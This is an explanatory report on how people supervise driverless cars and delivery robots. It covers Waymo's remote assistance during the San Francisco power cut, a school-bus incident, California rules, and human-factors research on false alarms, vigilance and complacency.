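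The car has to detect an imminent crash and brake without relying on the remote supervisor. The NTSB, the US federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes a collision in which a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked on its own and hit a student, who reported minor injuries. A remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb.

This is why one agent can serve so many cars. In February 2026, Waymo said that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*. That is about one for every 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once and some of the 70 belong to a team that handles collisions and the police. If each answer took 20 seconds, an agent could serve 43 cars as long as each car sent fewer than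 about four requests an hour. Nobody could watch 43 video feeds for danger, so a delivery company that relies on its supervisors to prevent crashes cannot use the same ratio.

Waymo's safety figures give the arrangement some support. The company claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). This is Waymo's own comparison, and it does not separate the effect of remote assistance from that of the driving software.

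### Stopping when nobody answers

An automatic stop gives the supervisor more time. If the delivery robot in the earlier example brakes as soon as it becomes unsure, it stops within 1.5 m and can then wait for minutes. Driverless cars generally stop and wait when they are confused, according to the safety researcher Philip Koopman, whom Fortune (2025) interviewed after the power cut.

An automatic stop helps only if the vehicle detects that something is wrong. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from freeways because they kept entering active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because their software had failed to recognise such zones and closed ramps.

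Engineers also have to decide what a vehicle does when its request for help goes unanswered. It can stay where it is, move out of the way, or continue cautiously. Staying put is reasonable for a few seconds, but the harm from blocking a road grows with time and with the number of other vehicles that are also stopped. The best choice may therefore change during a surge in requests, when an answer could take many minutes.

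For a delivery robot, stopping is usually safe on a wide pavement and dangerous halfway across a road. It could request any help it needs at the kerb and start to cross only when a supervisor is free. With ten people sharing 100 robots, this would seldom cause a delay. During a surge of requests, the robots would wait on the pavement instead of in traffic. Once in the road, a robot should probably finish crossing if its path is clear and its only problem is uncertainty.

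### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

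In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. It reported no notable trouble at dark signals in the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and agents answered more slowly. Cars waiting for confirmation stayed where they were until an agent replied, some at junctions. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began to park the cars or call them back.

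The fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the area. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. The total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the effect of the unanswered requests. Waymo also points out that it is not always possible to tell whether a stopped car needed help, the same difficulty as in recognising an unneeded intervention on a pavement.

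The dark signals alone may not explain the backlog. Even if all 7,000 crossings had happened within one hour and each had needed a 20-second answer, they would have kept only 39 people busy, and Waymo had about 70 on duty two months later. Perhaps answers took much longer, cars sent repeated requests, or most agents were busy with other cities and with cars stuck in traffic. Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or how long each one took.

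Many of the requests were probably false alerts, since the cars could usually handle dark signals. Waymo says that it set up the checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. After the backlog, it began alerting staff when such requests suddenly increase. It can now also mark a district as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This gives a car independent evidence that a signal is dark, which should improve the separation between real and false alerts as well as save time.

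That remedy is specific to power cuts. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of battery power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a junction where other Waymos lined up behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. Waymo blamed extreme congestion.

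Robotaxis had blocked one another during the power cut too. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, argues that clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is hard if remote assistance treats every car as independent. An agent can't free the third car in a line until somebody moves the first. The call-centre formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that dealing with one request has no effect on the others.

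### When stopping is dangerous

A stopped car is unlikely to hit anyone, but it can block emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the agency and the city's emergency services, lists three cases from the power cut. At about 2:20 pm, well before the surge in requests, firefighters arriving at the substation had to move a Waymo to let other crews in. A disabled Waymo later held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a street while a fire crew was trying to reach a burning building.

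Waymo's hotline for emergency workers, which was meant to solve such problems, also had a queue. The event that stopped the cars also kept the people who could have moved them busy. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly. The city received the most reports of problem vehicles between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. A company therefore has to act well before its staff are fully occupied, while cars can still reach a parking place and agents still have time to direct them. Waymo's new alert for sudden rises in requests could help.

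The number of remote agents matters less once a car needs someone on site. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reported that both sides at a hearing in March agreed that Waymo relied too much on emergency workers to move its cars. A company that uses automatic stops needs its own people nearby to retrieve the vehicles, and any comparison between automatic stops and reducing false alarms should include the cost of their work.

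### When the person gives the wrong answer

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped, as the law requires, and sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it. There was no crash, and the investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

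The request was useful if the car was unsure. Somebody was free to answer it, so more staff would not have prevented the mistake. The automatic stop had worked, but the human agent's answer undid it. Waymo says that its cars can reject an agent's advice, but this one did not. In December, the company had recalled more than 3,000 cars to update their software after other cars had passed school buses.

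One incident does not show how often agents are wrong, but even a low error rate would matter in a large fleet. If agents wrongly told a car to proceed once in 1,000 answers, a fleet that sent 10,000 such questions a day would get ten wrong answers daily.

A company could ask two agents before a car makes a dangerous move. Both would see the same video, so glare that hid the lights from one might well hide them from the other. Only if their mistakes were independent would both be wrong just once in a million times. Double-checking every request would also double the work. In the invented fleet of 100 robots with ten people, 17% of requests would then have to wait, up from 0.25%, and a further 50% increase in requests would fill everyone's time.

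Asking for a second opinion only when a wrong "go" could kill someone would take less staff time. The car could also stay stopped as long as its cameras detect flashing lights, even if the agent tells it to go. Both rules would keep some cars stopped unnecessarily, which is easier to accept behind a school bus than on an ambulance route.

### Rules on staffing and response times

The rules for driverless vehicles that California adopted in April 2026 set training standards for two jobs, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Remote drivers, who can drive the vehicle, need a special permit, while remote assistants, who only help a vehicle that drives itself, need an ordinary driving licence. An earlier draft would have required a permit for both.

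Zhou (2026) reports in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* that companies must also answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can order vehicles out of an area electronically. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. They address the dispatchers' long waits on hold, but the 30-second limit does not apply to requests from the cars, so a company could meet it and still leave hundreds of cars waiting at junctions.

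San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet, and to require exercises that test those plans. In its January filing, Waymo replied that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its new rules, since the company had already identified improvements. In March, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors its ratio of remote operators to vehicles in operation, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

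A fixed ratio of agents to cars would be a poor rule. One agent for 43 cars may be enough if each car sends a question once a day, but far too few if each sends one every five minutes. A regulator could instead set a scenario, such as a blackout across a third of the city at rush hour, and require the company to show how long its cars would wait for answers and how many would block a road while waiting.

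## Do false alarms make supervisors miss real failures?

False alarms take up supervisors' time, and they may also make supervisors stop believing alarms. Companies that hire more supervisors to deal with false alarms assume that lost time is the only problem. Extra staff can make up for lost time without anyone having to redesign a robot. They would help much less with distrust, because the new supervisors would stop believing alarms too.

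A false alarm takes up a supervisor's time, and she may then need a moment to work out what has changed when she goes back to the other robots. Repeated false alarms can also make her stop believing the alerts, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. After many of them, she may respond late to the next alert, or not at all.

### Compliance and reliance

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to act on an alert, from reliance, the tendency to do nothing as long as no alert comes. A supervisor complies when she opens a robot's feed as soon as it sends an alert, and she relies on the alarm system when she does other work while there are no alerts.

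A perfectly rational supervisor would base her compliance on how often alerts are right, and her reliance on how often silent robots are fine. False alerts would then make her slower to act on an alert, but wouldn't make her watch silent robots more closely. If false alerts also lowered her reliance, she would keep checking robots that hadn't sent an alert, and use up the attention that the alerts were supposed to save.

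### Laboratory experiments on false alerts

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who controlled a drifting ball with a joystick while they monitored a gauge. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Students had to work out its value, compare it with a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds, and press a key if the value was outside the range. Three of the four groups had an automatic aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure.

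Each student did 80 trials, 40 of which had a failure. One aid made no mistakes. The false-alarm-prone aid caught all 40 failures but also raised an alert on 32 of the 40 safe trials. The miss-prone aid raised no false alerts but caught only 8 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of trials, and the researchers told students which kind of mistake to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
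|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time after a true alert | 0.91 s | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Students' d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Failures overlooked | – | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| Safe trials reported as failures | – | 7% | 30% | 18% |

The group without an aid heard no alerts, so its response time comes from the corresponding trials. The last two rows follow from how often students agreed with the aid.

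Students with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse than students with no aid, but they didn't ignore it. They overlooked only slightly more failures than with the perfect aid (7% against 4%). Most of the drop in d′ came from students reporting failures that hadn't happened. They accepted 35% of the false alerts, and so reported a failure on almost a third of safe trials.

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid, though, took 1.3 seconds longer to respond to a true alert than students with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge before they believed the alert. They had time to check in the experiment, because a failure stayed on the gauge for at least 18 seconds. A robot moving at 3 m/s covers almost 4 m in 1.3 seconds. If its alert comes 1.5 seconds before the robot must brake, a supervisor who responds as fast as the average student with the perfect aid will stop it in time,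 but one who is 1.3 seconds slower will not.

False alerts also reduced reliance. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid gave an alert. Yet even when there was no alert, they controlled the ball worse than students with the perfect aid (p < 0.01), which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect using an eye tracker in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Frequent false alerts drew pilots' eyes to the gauges and away from their other work.

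Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. The constant alerts may have distracted students, or irritated them so much that they stopped trusting anything about the aid. Students may also have read the gauge in advance to judge the next alert faster. A supervisor who did the same would keep glancing at robots that hadn't sent an alert.

It is hard to say how large these effects would be for delivery robots, because failures were so common in the experiment. Each student heard 72 alerts from the false-alarm-prone aid, and 40 of them (56%) were right. Researchers often describe an aid by its reliability, the share of all its decisions that are right. *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) cites a review of earlier experiments that found an aid was worse than no aid when its reliability was below about 70%. An aid can be well above that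 level and still give mostly false alarms. The detector in the earlier example was right on 95% of its checks, but only 1 in 54 of its alerts was real, a much smaller share than in the experiment.

Other experiments conflict on which kind of mistake does more harm. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that student pilots complied less with an aid that raised more false alerts, but did better at the flying task they were doing at the same time. In Colcombe's dissertation, aids with more false alarms made people worse at a similar second task and impaired their working memory. Both results are plausible, because responding to alerts takes attention and learning to ignore them frees some of it.

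The difference may also depend on the person. Chen and Terrence had 24 students act as the gunner of a simulated tank, looking for enemy soldiers while they also ran a ground robot and answered questions. An aid signalled the direction of a target with a vibration and a dot on the screen. It was right 60% of the time, and its errors were mostly false alarms for half of the students and mostly misses for the other half. Students who rated their control of attention highly found more soldiers with the miss-prone aid, apparently because they disregarded many of the false-alarm-prone aid's cues. Students who rated it low found more with the false-alarm-prone aid, because they followed its cues but relied too much on the miss-prone aid to alert them to targets.

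This interaction was significant (p < 0.05), but with 12 students per aid, each subgroup had only about six people. On average, students with the false-alarm-prone aid found 66% of the soldiers, and those with the miss-prone aid found 55%. This is the opposite of what the gauge experiment would lead us to expect, but the researchers did not report a significant overall difference.

*Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011) reports a similar experiment in which people managed four simulated ground robots with help from RoboLeader, a software agent that recommended route changes and was right either 60% or 90% of the time. Whether its mistakes were mostly false alarms or mostly misses affected how well people found targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation. All of these tasks involve searching the screen,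 so the mistakes probably changed where people looked. The results may not apply to warnings that a robot is about to crash, because RoboLeader gave advice about routes.

In the outdoor trial by Jiang and colleagues, people decided for themselves whether each alert needed a response. Alerts from simple rules were less often useful than requests from a learned system, and recovery after them took about three seconds longer. A cry-wolf effect would produce this kind of delay, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. The two systems also raised alerts in different situations, so the problems behind the rule-based alerts may have taken longer to fix.

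### A field study of air traffic controllers

People who work with alarms every day may behave differently from students. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in working controllers, whose computers warn them when two aircraft are about to come too close. They used radar tracks around 497 alerts at five control facilities to record whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how long that took, and whether the aircraft came too close.

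The researchers classified 47% of the alerts as false. At facilities with more false alerts, air traffic controllers did not leave more true alerts unanswered or respond more slowly, which would have suggested that false alerts had made them distrust the system. Aircraft also did not come too close to each other more often at those facilities. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

A false-alert rate of 47% isn't unusual in this work. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008) that 62% of conflict alerts for en route aircraft and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances. In an African control system covered by *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts to be false.

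The field study is good evidence against a large cry-wolf effect in this group, but it could have missed a modest one. It included only about 260 true alerts, or roughly 50 per facility, and one facility that is unusual for some other reason can skew a comparison of five. All five facilities also had some false alerts. If a few are enough to lower trust, controllers at every facility may already have been slower than they would have been with a perfect system.

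In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* (2023), drivers who had received at least one false warning of an approaching emergency vehicle moved over more slowly at a later true warning than drivers who had received only true ones. Drivers who had received two false warnings were no slower than those who had received one, so comparing only those two groups would have suggested that false alarms do no harm.

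### When it is easy to check an alert

Controllers can check an alert at a glance, so they don't have to decide whether to believe it. They already have both aircraft on the screen and usually know where each is going, whereas the students had to do arithmetic on a badly designed gauge.

Many of the controllers' false alerts may also have been early rather than baseless. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (2026) notes that an early warning is more likely to turn out false because the danger has more time to disappear. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, and that many were so brief that the controller must already have dealt with the problem. Such an alert is useless, but the two aircraft really were converging, so it gives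 the controller little reason to doubt the next one.

This also limits what the field study can show about trust. If a controller turns an aircraft before the alert sounds, her actions don't show whether she would have believed the alert. The controllers may have trusted the alerts despite the false alarms, or may rarely have needed them.

Nurses often have to walk to a patient to check an alarm, and the results there are worse. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviews 48 studies that looked at alerts from wearable monitors. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. False or useless alerts interrupted nurses and added to their work, and some nurses ignored alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was deteriorating. In a few cases staff switched the alarms off. The review shows that trained professionals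 can stop responding to alarms, but its count of studies doesn't show how many emergencies nurses missed, and it combines lost time with lost trust.

People sometimes ignore warnings even when they can easily check them. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants watched road scenes in which they could see any hazard for themselves, and they ignored the warning sounds whether these were mostly right or mostly wrong. The paper lists driving studies in which false alarms reduced compliance and others in which they made no difference. In one study false alarms helped, because people who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it failed to warn them, though ignoring a warning is much safer when the hazard is in plain view.

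None of these studies varied only the effort of checking, so we can only guess that this effort explains the difference between controllers and students. If it does, easier checks would reduce both the time false alarms take and the temptation to ignore them. Suppose the invented team of ten robots has 60 false alarms an hour, and every real failure also raises an alert. As before, a failure counts as lost if it begins while the supervisor is busy.

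| How the supervisor handles alerts | Share of time busy | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every alert for 20 seconds | 1/3 | 67% |
| Ignores half of them at random | 1/6 | 42% |
| Checks every alert for 5 seconds and wrongly dismisses 5% of real failures | 1/12 | 87% |

Ignoring half of the alerts frees some of the supervisor's time, but she misses far more failures that way than the extra time lets her catch. The quick check works best even though it is less accurate.

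A supervisor who waits for alerts from robots is in some ways more like the nurse than the controller. When an alert arrives, she doesn't know where that robot was going or what it had just done, so she has to work this out from the video. A map of the team, a few seconds of replay and boxes around the obstacles the robot has detected would make the check quicker. They would probably also help keep the cry-wolf effect small, but none of these studies tested that.

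### The cost of interruptions

The time spent handling a false alarm is easy to calculate, but it is harder to know whether the interruption does further harm after it ends. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, cite evidence that operators of several robots respond more slowly when they switch between tasks, for example from looking for targets to managing the spacing of a convoy. If a supervisor needs a few seconds to refocus after each of 60 false alarms an hour, the alarms take up more time than the earlier figures for busy supervisors suggest.

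Dahiya, Cai and colleagues tested this at the University of Waterloo in 2023, in *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*. Their 39 participants watched recorded video from either four or nine robots driving through a building, and reported any robot that had stopped, was circling on the spot or kept turning from side to side. Everyone did the task without interruptions, with interruptions about robot faults, and with unrelated interruptions. In the fault interruptions, participants answered questions about a robot that might be faulty, and sometimes it turned out to be fine. In the unrelated ones, they copied out a message to a colleague.

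Neither kind of interruption significantly changed the share of faults that participants reported (p = 0.81) or how quickly they reported them (p = 0.95). The number of robots had a large effect on both. *Roboleader*, an earlier study of the RoboLeader agent, likewise found that people supervising eight robots detected fewer targets and knew less about the situation than people supervising four.

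In the Waterloo study, participants were no slower on this task once they had returned from an interruption. The researchers did not count the time participants spent away from the screen, so if a robot developed a fault during an interruption, the clock started only when the participant came back. The result therefore does not show that interruptions are harmless when a robot fails while the supervisor is busy elsewhere.

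The task also made faults easy to catch. A robot was faulty almost 30% of the time, each fault lasted at least 20 seconds, and participants could recognise one from what the robot was doing at that moment. Dahiya and colleagues suggest that interruptions did little harm because participants had so little to remember. A supervisor following a robot's approach to a busy crossing would have more to recall after an interruption. Participants monitored the robots for only two minutes in each condition, which is too short to show how interruptions affect a supervisor over a whole shift.

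Participants reported a higher workload when they were interrupted, whether by fault questions or unrelated messages, although with nine robots the increase from fault questions alone was not significant (p = 0.115). Unrelated messages were worse, and participants rated returning to the robots about three points harder after them on a 20-point scale. Dahiya and colleagues recommend postponing unrelated work, or having someone other than the person watching the robots correct faults.

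A false alert about another robot is more like the fault questions than the messages, so its after-effects may be relatively mild. Most of the harm probably comes from the time the supervisor spends checking the alert instead of watching the other robots. That harm depends on how long each check takes and how quickly the other robots could get into trouble.

### False alarms from the supervisor's own judgement

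Nearly all of this evidence concerns alerts from machines, whereas an unneeded intervention starts with the supervisor deciding that a working robot is about to crash.

An unneeded intervention takes up a supervisor's time, just as a false alert does. While she controls one robot, she can't properly watch the others. The intervention may take even longer than a false alert, because she can dismiss an alert after looking at the video, but a robot she has stopped also has to get moving again. However, switching between robots could disrupt her less when she chooses the moment herself, because she can finish checking one robot before turning to another, which an alert may not allow. The published results of the 2018 experiment leave out collisions, so they don't show how many crashes resulted from unneeded interventions.

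The cry-wolf effect does not apply as easily to supervising robots, because it depends on a person finding out that an alarm was false. In the gauge experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the student had been right. A supervisor who stops a robot usually does not find out whether the stop was needed, and may even count a needless stop as a success.

If a supervisor learns that some of her alarms were false, from replays or from watching robots without intervening, she may start to doubt her sense of danger and wait longer before she acts. No experiment described here tested whether people do this, or whether they wait too long. Waiting longer would not always be harmful, because in the earlier figures the supervisor of a large team caught more failures by holding back.

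The two kinds of false alarm do have one measured connection. Students accepted about a third of the aid's false alerts and reported failures that did not exist. A robot that raises false alerts too often could therefore lead its supervisor to stop it needlessly when she would otherwise have left it alone. In the experiment, a student who made a wrong report saw a red flash on the screen and perhaps lost part of a performance bonus, so people may be more careful with a real robot. But a company that counts only the alerts its supervisors dismiss will miss the false alerts they believed.

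## Does removing false alarms leave supervisors less ready?

Suppose a company cuts a supervisor's false alarms from 60 an hour to five, while her ten robots still produce one real failure every ten hours. She may stop watching closely, expect every robot to work without help, and be out of practice when one fails. If so, the false alarms were useful because they kept her looking at the robots and handling the controls.

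False alarms are an inefficient way to keep the supervisor ready, since they take up a third of her time and she finds nothing wrong when she checks them. In the gauge experiment, students who heard frequent false alerts apparently looked at the gauge more often, but still judged it less accurately than students who had no alerts.

The worry also combines several separate effects. People detect less as a watch goes on, miss more when what they are looking for is rare, and check a machine less when it usually works. Removing false alarms doesn't affect all of these in the same way.

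### Long watches with little to do

People tend to miss more signals the longer they keep watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* describes Mackworth's experiment, in which operators monitored a simulated radar display for infrequent signals and their accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still can't fully explain it after more than 75 years.

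Hancock, a critic of this research, argues that the laboratory creates the decline by making people keep an artificial watch. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* replies that drivers of automated cars and people doing surveillance and military monitoring also get worse at detecting critical events over time. Hancock's objection seems weak for robot supervisors because a company that tells someone to watch ten video feeds imposes much the same task as the laboratory.

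A person's attention can drift because nothing requires a response, as well as because time has passed. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) describes how this can happen to drivers of partly automated cars on monotonous motorways. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of inactivity and time in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. Twelve people monitored a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each significant change it made followed a rule. The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. People responded more slowly after longer waits, and they looked around the display less both after long waits and late in the session.

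This experiment is the most direct support for the worry, because removing false alarms lengthens the waits between alarms. A supervisor with five alarms an hour waits 12 minutes on average, far longer than anyone waited in the experiment. But every change in the experiment called for a real decision, so it doesn't show that false alarms would keep people as quick as those changes did. The experiment also involved only 12 people and one simulated aircraft, and the analysis left out the changes that people didn't respond to.

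*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that vigilance experiments use brief signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. Signs of robot failure can be brief or lasting. A supervisor whose attention lapses for three seconds may miss a robot about to hit a bicycle, but she can still find one stuck in a pothole when she looks again.

### When real failures are rare

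People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. This is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

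Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but rarity had no reliable effect on how well they could tell targets from everything else. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished.

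The prevalence effect is a poor argument for keeping false alerts. It depends on what share of the things a supervisor judges are real failures, and false alerts lower that share. Removing them should make her readier to believe the rest. If the invented team's 600 false alarms per failure are all alerts, only 1 alert in 601 is real, or about 0.17%. The company would have to remove about five sixths of the false ones to reach the 1% at which Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets. If a supervisor watches the feeds without alerts, reducing unneeded interventions doesn't change the number of real failures, so the effect gives no reason to expect her to get worse.

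Caruso and colleagues found that people's threshold moved more in experiments where they got feedback on their accuracy after every trial. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. A supervisor who checks false alerts all day also keeps finding that nothing was there. Replays after each stop that show her the robot would have coped could have a similar effect and make her too slow to act. A summary at the end of a shift may be safer, since summaries had no reliable effect on the threshold, but the evidence on them comes from a single publication.

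Without feedback, people sorting items into categories sometimes do the opposite and start to include borderline cases when clear examples become rare. A supervisor whose robots improve might likewise begin stopping them for small wobbles she used to ignore, bringing back some of the unneeded interventions the company had removed. This reversal hasn't appeared reliably when people search for a target, so it may not happen when they look for failing robots.

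### Robots that usually cope

Automation complacency means watching an automated system too little, usually because it seldom fails. People are worse at detecting a machine's failures when those failures are rare, so making a robot more reliable can make its supervisor worse at catching the failures that remain. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, reviews research on complacency, including a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which people monitored a simulated industrial system.

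*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found something similar among people overseeing software agents, who were more likely to notice a hidden defect if it came right after a visible failure. One participant, who had failed a task after expecting to pass, suspected a trap and checked the next round more thoroughly. The advantage shrank if the agent did even one thing correctly in between.

The participants became more careful after real failures. False alarms may have the opposite effect, because each one shows the supervisor that the detector was wrong and the robot was driving well. After hundreds of them, she may distrust the alerts, as in the cry-wolf effect, and trust the driving too much. Removing false alarms could still increase complacency, because robots that never trigger an alarm look more dependable.

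An unneeded intervention at least gives a supervisor practice at the controls. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator, rather than eliminate them, if the operator must still handle abnormal conditions. Skills fade without use, so an operator who takes over only when something goes wrong may be badly prepared for the hardest part of the job. A supervisor who steers a robot only once a week could have the same problem.

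Needless stops, though, mostly give the supervisor practice at pressing the button, which is easy, and teach her little about freeing a robot that has actually failed. Practicing robot recovery on a closed course for an hour a week would take 2.5% of a 40-hour week and wouldn't disturb any deliveries. None of the studies described here tested how much practice the supervisor of a robot team needs.

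### The braking delay in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. A human driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The software contained a delay meant to prevent false alarms, in this case hard braking for hazards that didn't exist.

The delay applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than the software allowed. For one second, the software didn't brake while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The driver could take over, but the car didn't alert her that the delay had begun. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision afterwards, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard just to make the impact less severe.

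| Time before impact | Speed | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Recognises the emergency and starts the delay | Looking down |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Ends the delay, sounds the alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

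Between the first two rows, the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and discarded her previous positions each time, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

The delay wasn't the only setting that made the crash worse. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at the full 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17. But the limit on how fast the braking could build up would have kept it at 30 to 35 mph, even without the delay. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize their commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

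The driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and that the probable cause was her failure to pay attention. Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and its failure to guard against complacency contributed to the crash.

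An alert at the start of the delay would probably have come too late to prevent the collision. Nineteen minutes earlier, the car had warned her that it was about to hand back control, and she took control three seconds later. That was a good response from someone who was probably distracted, but it was much longer than the 1.2 seconds that an alert at the start of the delay would have given her. The delay made safety depend on her already watching, even though she had seldom needed to intervene.

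This case shows that engineers can remove a false alarm by leaving the danger to a person who isn't ready to handle it. But it involved one vehicle with one driver, and it doesn't show that a lack of alarms made her look at her phone. She started the show before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that trip can't explain why she started watching.

Uber later removed the delay in stages and reported no increase in needless hard braking. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45, so the result may not hold at the old speed.

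Detectors that alert a supervisor only after a risk score has stayed high for a while involve the same trade-off. A delivery robot moving at 3 m/s covers 3 m in one second, twice its stopping distance. Engineers can avoid much of the danger by letting the robot brake at once and delaying only the call to the supervisor. A needless stop on a pavement delays the robot by a few seconds, and if the hazard disappears, the supervisor doesn't have to be interrupted.

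### Staged failures

Airport security has one way to keep people looking for something they rarely see. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn immediately that it was fake, and those whose monthly score falls too low have to retrain.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 25 of 250 ordinary searches. In one condition, the researchers scattered 50 extra searches among these, all with a T and followed by feedback. In another, they added 50 extra searches in a single burst, half with a T. Both versions helped students find significantly more of the Ts in the ordinary searches (p < 0.001), while false alarms stayed below 2.2%.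 Students took about 8% longer to decide that a display had no T.

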